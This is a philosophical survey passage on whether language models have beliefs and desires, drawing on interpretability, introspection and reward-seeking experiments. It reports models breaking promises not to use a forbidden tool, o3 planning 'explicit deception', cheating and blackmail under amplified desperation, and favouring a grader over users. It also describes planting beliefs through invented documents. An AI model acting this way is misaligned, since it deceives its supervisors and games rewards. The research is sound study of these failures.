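If a model has a degree of belief *z* that the patient is ill, that one number should predict all its answers about the patient. For decisions with a stated threshold *τ*, Smolin and Wilder assumed that the model says yes with a probability *P* such that

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *α* + *β*[ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)) − ln(*τ*/(1 − *τ*))].

*α* allows for a general bias towards yes or no, and *β* measures how sharply the model's decisions depend on its degree of belief. Suppose that missing an ill patient is twice as bad as ordering a needless test. The test is then worth ordering if the probability of illness is above one third, so *τ* = 1/3. With *α* = 0 and *β* = 4, a model whose degree of belief that the patient is ill is 0.5 will order the test about 94 per cent of the time, and one whose degree of belief is 0.2 will order it about 6 per cent of the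 time.

To test the idea, they estimated *z* from a model's answers to some of the prompts and predicted its answers to the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions remained accurate for types of decision and subject areas that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not detectably improve them. Weaker models were much less predictable.

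This answers Worden's doubt that anyone can predict a large network from a short description, at least for yes-or-no questions like these. It is also close to what Dennett meant by a real pattern, because one number replaces a long list of separate tendencies. The number *z* resembles Neal Miller's inner variable of thirst, and a behaviourist can accept both as convenient summaries. Fodor would want to find *z* inside the model. A fictionalist can say that the numbers show when it is appropriate to pretend that a model has an inner opinion about the patient, though the formula would predict just as well if nobody called *z* a belief.

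In this experiment, Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, split the conversation into several copies, and compared the copies' degrees of belief. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully as the model reasoned. Two conversations with the same model may therefore involve different beliefs about the same patient, so it can be misleading to ask what "the model" thinks.

### What models report about themselves

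Asking a language model about its inner states, if it has any, may not reveal them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model gives the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

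People also give false accounts of how they reached a decision, as the stocking and photograph experiments showed, but the model's case is clearer because researchers could see the method it actually used. The case fits Skinner's view that speakers describe private events in words learned from others, since the model was trained on many explanations of addition by people who carry the 1. It also fits Churchland's view that introspection applies a learned theory to oneself. But neither Skinner nor Churchland can use it as evidence against inner processes, because Lindsey and colleagues showed that the model's report was false by finding the process that produced the sum. The model also lacked the kind of training that Jones gave Dick in Sellars's story, since its training had not rewarded correct descriptions of its own arithmetic.

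Later in 2025 Lindsey tested whether models can ever report an inner state correctly. He found the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. In some successful trials it reported noticing something before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

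In another of his experiments, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Models usually said that the word was an accident. When he also planted the matching concept in their earlier activations, they more often accepted the word as their own and made up a reason for writing it. Their judgement about what they had intended therefore depended partly on those activations.

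A model that names a planted concept is doing roughly what Dick does when he says what he is thinking, and this favours a realist account of at least some self-reports. However, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald reported in 2026 that large open models could often detect that something unusual had happened inside them but could not reliably identify it, and tended to guess common words such as "apple". Skinner could compare this with a child who feels that something is wrong but has learned only a few crude words for it. A dispositionalist could also accept these results, because noticing a planted pattern is a different ability from believing something, and the experiments did not try to plant beliefs.

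In 2026 Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic also looked for emotions. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions and identified the pattern of activations that went with each emotion. The patterns also appeared outside the stories, in situations that suited the emotion. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, for instance, the fear pattern grew stronger as the dose rose. Strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks or resort to blackmail in a test, and strengthening the calm pattern made it less likely to do so.

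These states influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do, so realists can count them as inner causes. But they are not good evidence that the model *feels* desperate. The same pattern can become active when the model reads or writes about somebody else's emotion, and Sofroniew and colleagues say their findings do not imply that the model has any subjective experience. Schwitzgebel, who thinks feelings are part of a complete belief or emotion, can say that such a model has only some of the relevant dispositions. Someone who thinks a pain or a fear is just a state with certain causes and effects would have to take the result more seriously.

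### Two copies with opposite beliefs

An experiment published in July 2026 comes close to testing whether a language model with the same beliefs acts differently when its desires differ. Developers train models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which an automated grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way may learn to do what its users and developers want, or it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

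In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by giving opposite beliefs to copies of OpenAI's model o3, taken from several stages of a training run that included no safety training. One copy learned from thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on those wishes, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and received a programming task that it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

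| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents' claims about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. The natural explanation is that both versions of the model acquired the same beliefs from the documents, but the later one cared much more about pleasing the grader. The later version may also have absorbed the documents better, though other tests by Højmark and colleagues, on harmless matters of programming style, provide some evidence against this. As training went on, models sided more with the grader against users, leadership or an invented European law, but their choices in conflicts between those other parties changed comparatively little.

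In this design, Højmark and colleagues count a model as believing new information only if it acts as if the information were true, and doesn't just repeat it when asked. Models usually recalled the documents correctly when questioned directly, but sometimes failed to use them in a task. If a model's behaviour does not change, the researchers cannot easily tell whether it is indifferent to the grader or failed to use what it learned. This is the old difficulty that beliefs and desires produce behaviour only in combination. To address it in part, the researchers trained other models to please one known party and checked that the method could identify that party. It usually could, although a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of the four tests.

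One unwanted result in early trials looked very much like reasoning from a belief. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that European law favoured a certain style of programming, concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. A rule that linked the documents directly to the behaviour would not predict this unless it also included the model's goal.

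Other experiments show that planted beliefs differ in strength. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that when users argued against a planted belief, models gave it up more easily if it had been set in the prompt than if it had been acquired from training documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that documents implant a belief best when they state the claim directly and agree with one another, and that looking realistic or coming from a credible source matters much less. In this respect the training resembles repetition more than persuasion, since a sensible person would trust a textbook more than an anonymous page.

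Lewis's account fits the promise-breaking experiment particularly well, because he defined beliefs and desires together by how they combine to produce acts. But the researchers did not have to find either state inside the model, so an interpretationist can explain the result just as easily. Skinner would have found the subject familiar, since a grader that rewards some acts and not others is a contingency of reinforcement. He could call the documents a set of rules, and say that the later model had a longer history of reinforcement for doing what graders reward. This explains why training increased the effect, but it explains less well how a model could respond suitably to an invented grader that had never rewarded it. It also has to rely on what the documents mean, as Skinner's account of the man and the mugger did. An eliminativist can say that a better theory would explain the same results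 without beliefs or desires, but nobody yet has such a theory that would have suggested the experiment.

Evidence from inside a model supports realism more directly. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's June 2026 report on its model Claude Fable 5. Probes showed that the model represented training tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat on, and the difference grew as training continued. When researchers changed the activations to counteract the model's representation of its grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This result meets the standard of use, although representing a grader does not amount to having a belief about what the grader wants.

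### Telling a lie from a mistake

Developers would like a detector that warns them when a model is trying to deceive them. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, so to test a lie detector, researchers need examples in which they know what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have enough such examples.

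Some deceptive behaviour requires no beliefs about anyone. A stick insect deceives birds by its shape, and a dog that whines at the door to play in the garden may only have learned that whining opens the door. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to users called Alice, but it may just be responding to the name rather than trying to make Alice believe something false. To find out, researchers have to test whether the behaviour changes sensibly when the other party's beliefs change. For example, a dog that keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner is probably not thinking about what the owner believes.

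Role-play makes it even harder to tell what a model believes. In one common test, the prompt tells a model that it is a secret service agent whose facility has had a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said that everything was safe, but it also described its own rigid posture and pounding adrenaline, as a novelist might. The test counts this answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was talking to the President. When they asked it who would write prompts like these, it very often suggested an AI safety researcher or an engineer.

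If pretence is a public activity, as Toon holds, a model can take part in it regardless of what happens inside the model. But a developer needs to know whether the model would mislead a real supervisor, and its behaviour when playing a fictional agent may be poor evidence of that.

A prompt can also change what a model seems to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, this resistance disappeared. They concluded that the first prompt had probably changed the model's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie. The case is less clear on Schwitzgebel's account, because the model has the tendencies that go with the belief during one conversation but loses them when the next begins. A realist might use a probe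 to find out whether Gemini's activations represented the sentence as true. But to trust the probe, researchers would first need cases in which they already knew whether a model was lying.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it meant to deceive. In one of the promise-breaking tests, o3 wrote that it would promise not to use the tool and then use it, and called this "explicit deception". Models do not always write down such plans, so a detector that worked only when they did would miss the most worrying cases. What a model writes can also be evidence that it was not lying. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help him build a biological weapon, and tells the model to reply with a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter, which looks like an attempt to mislead him, but it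 then told him that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan.
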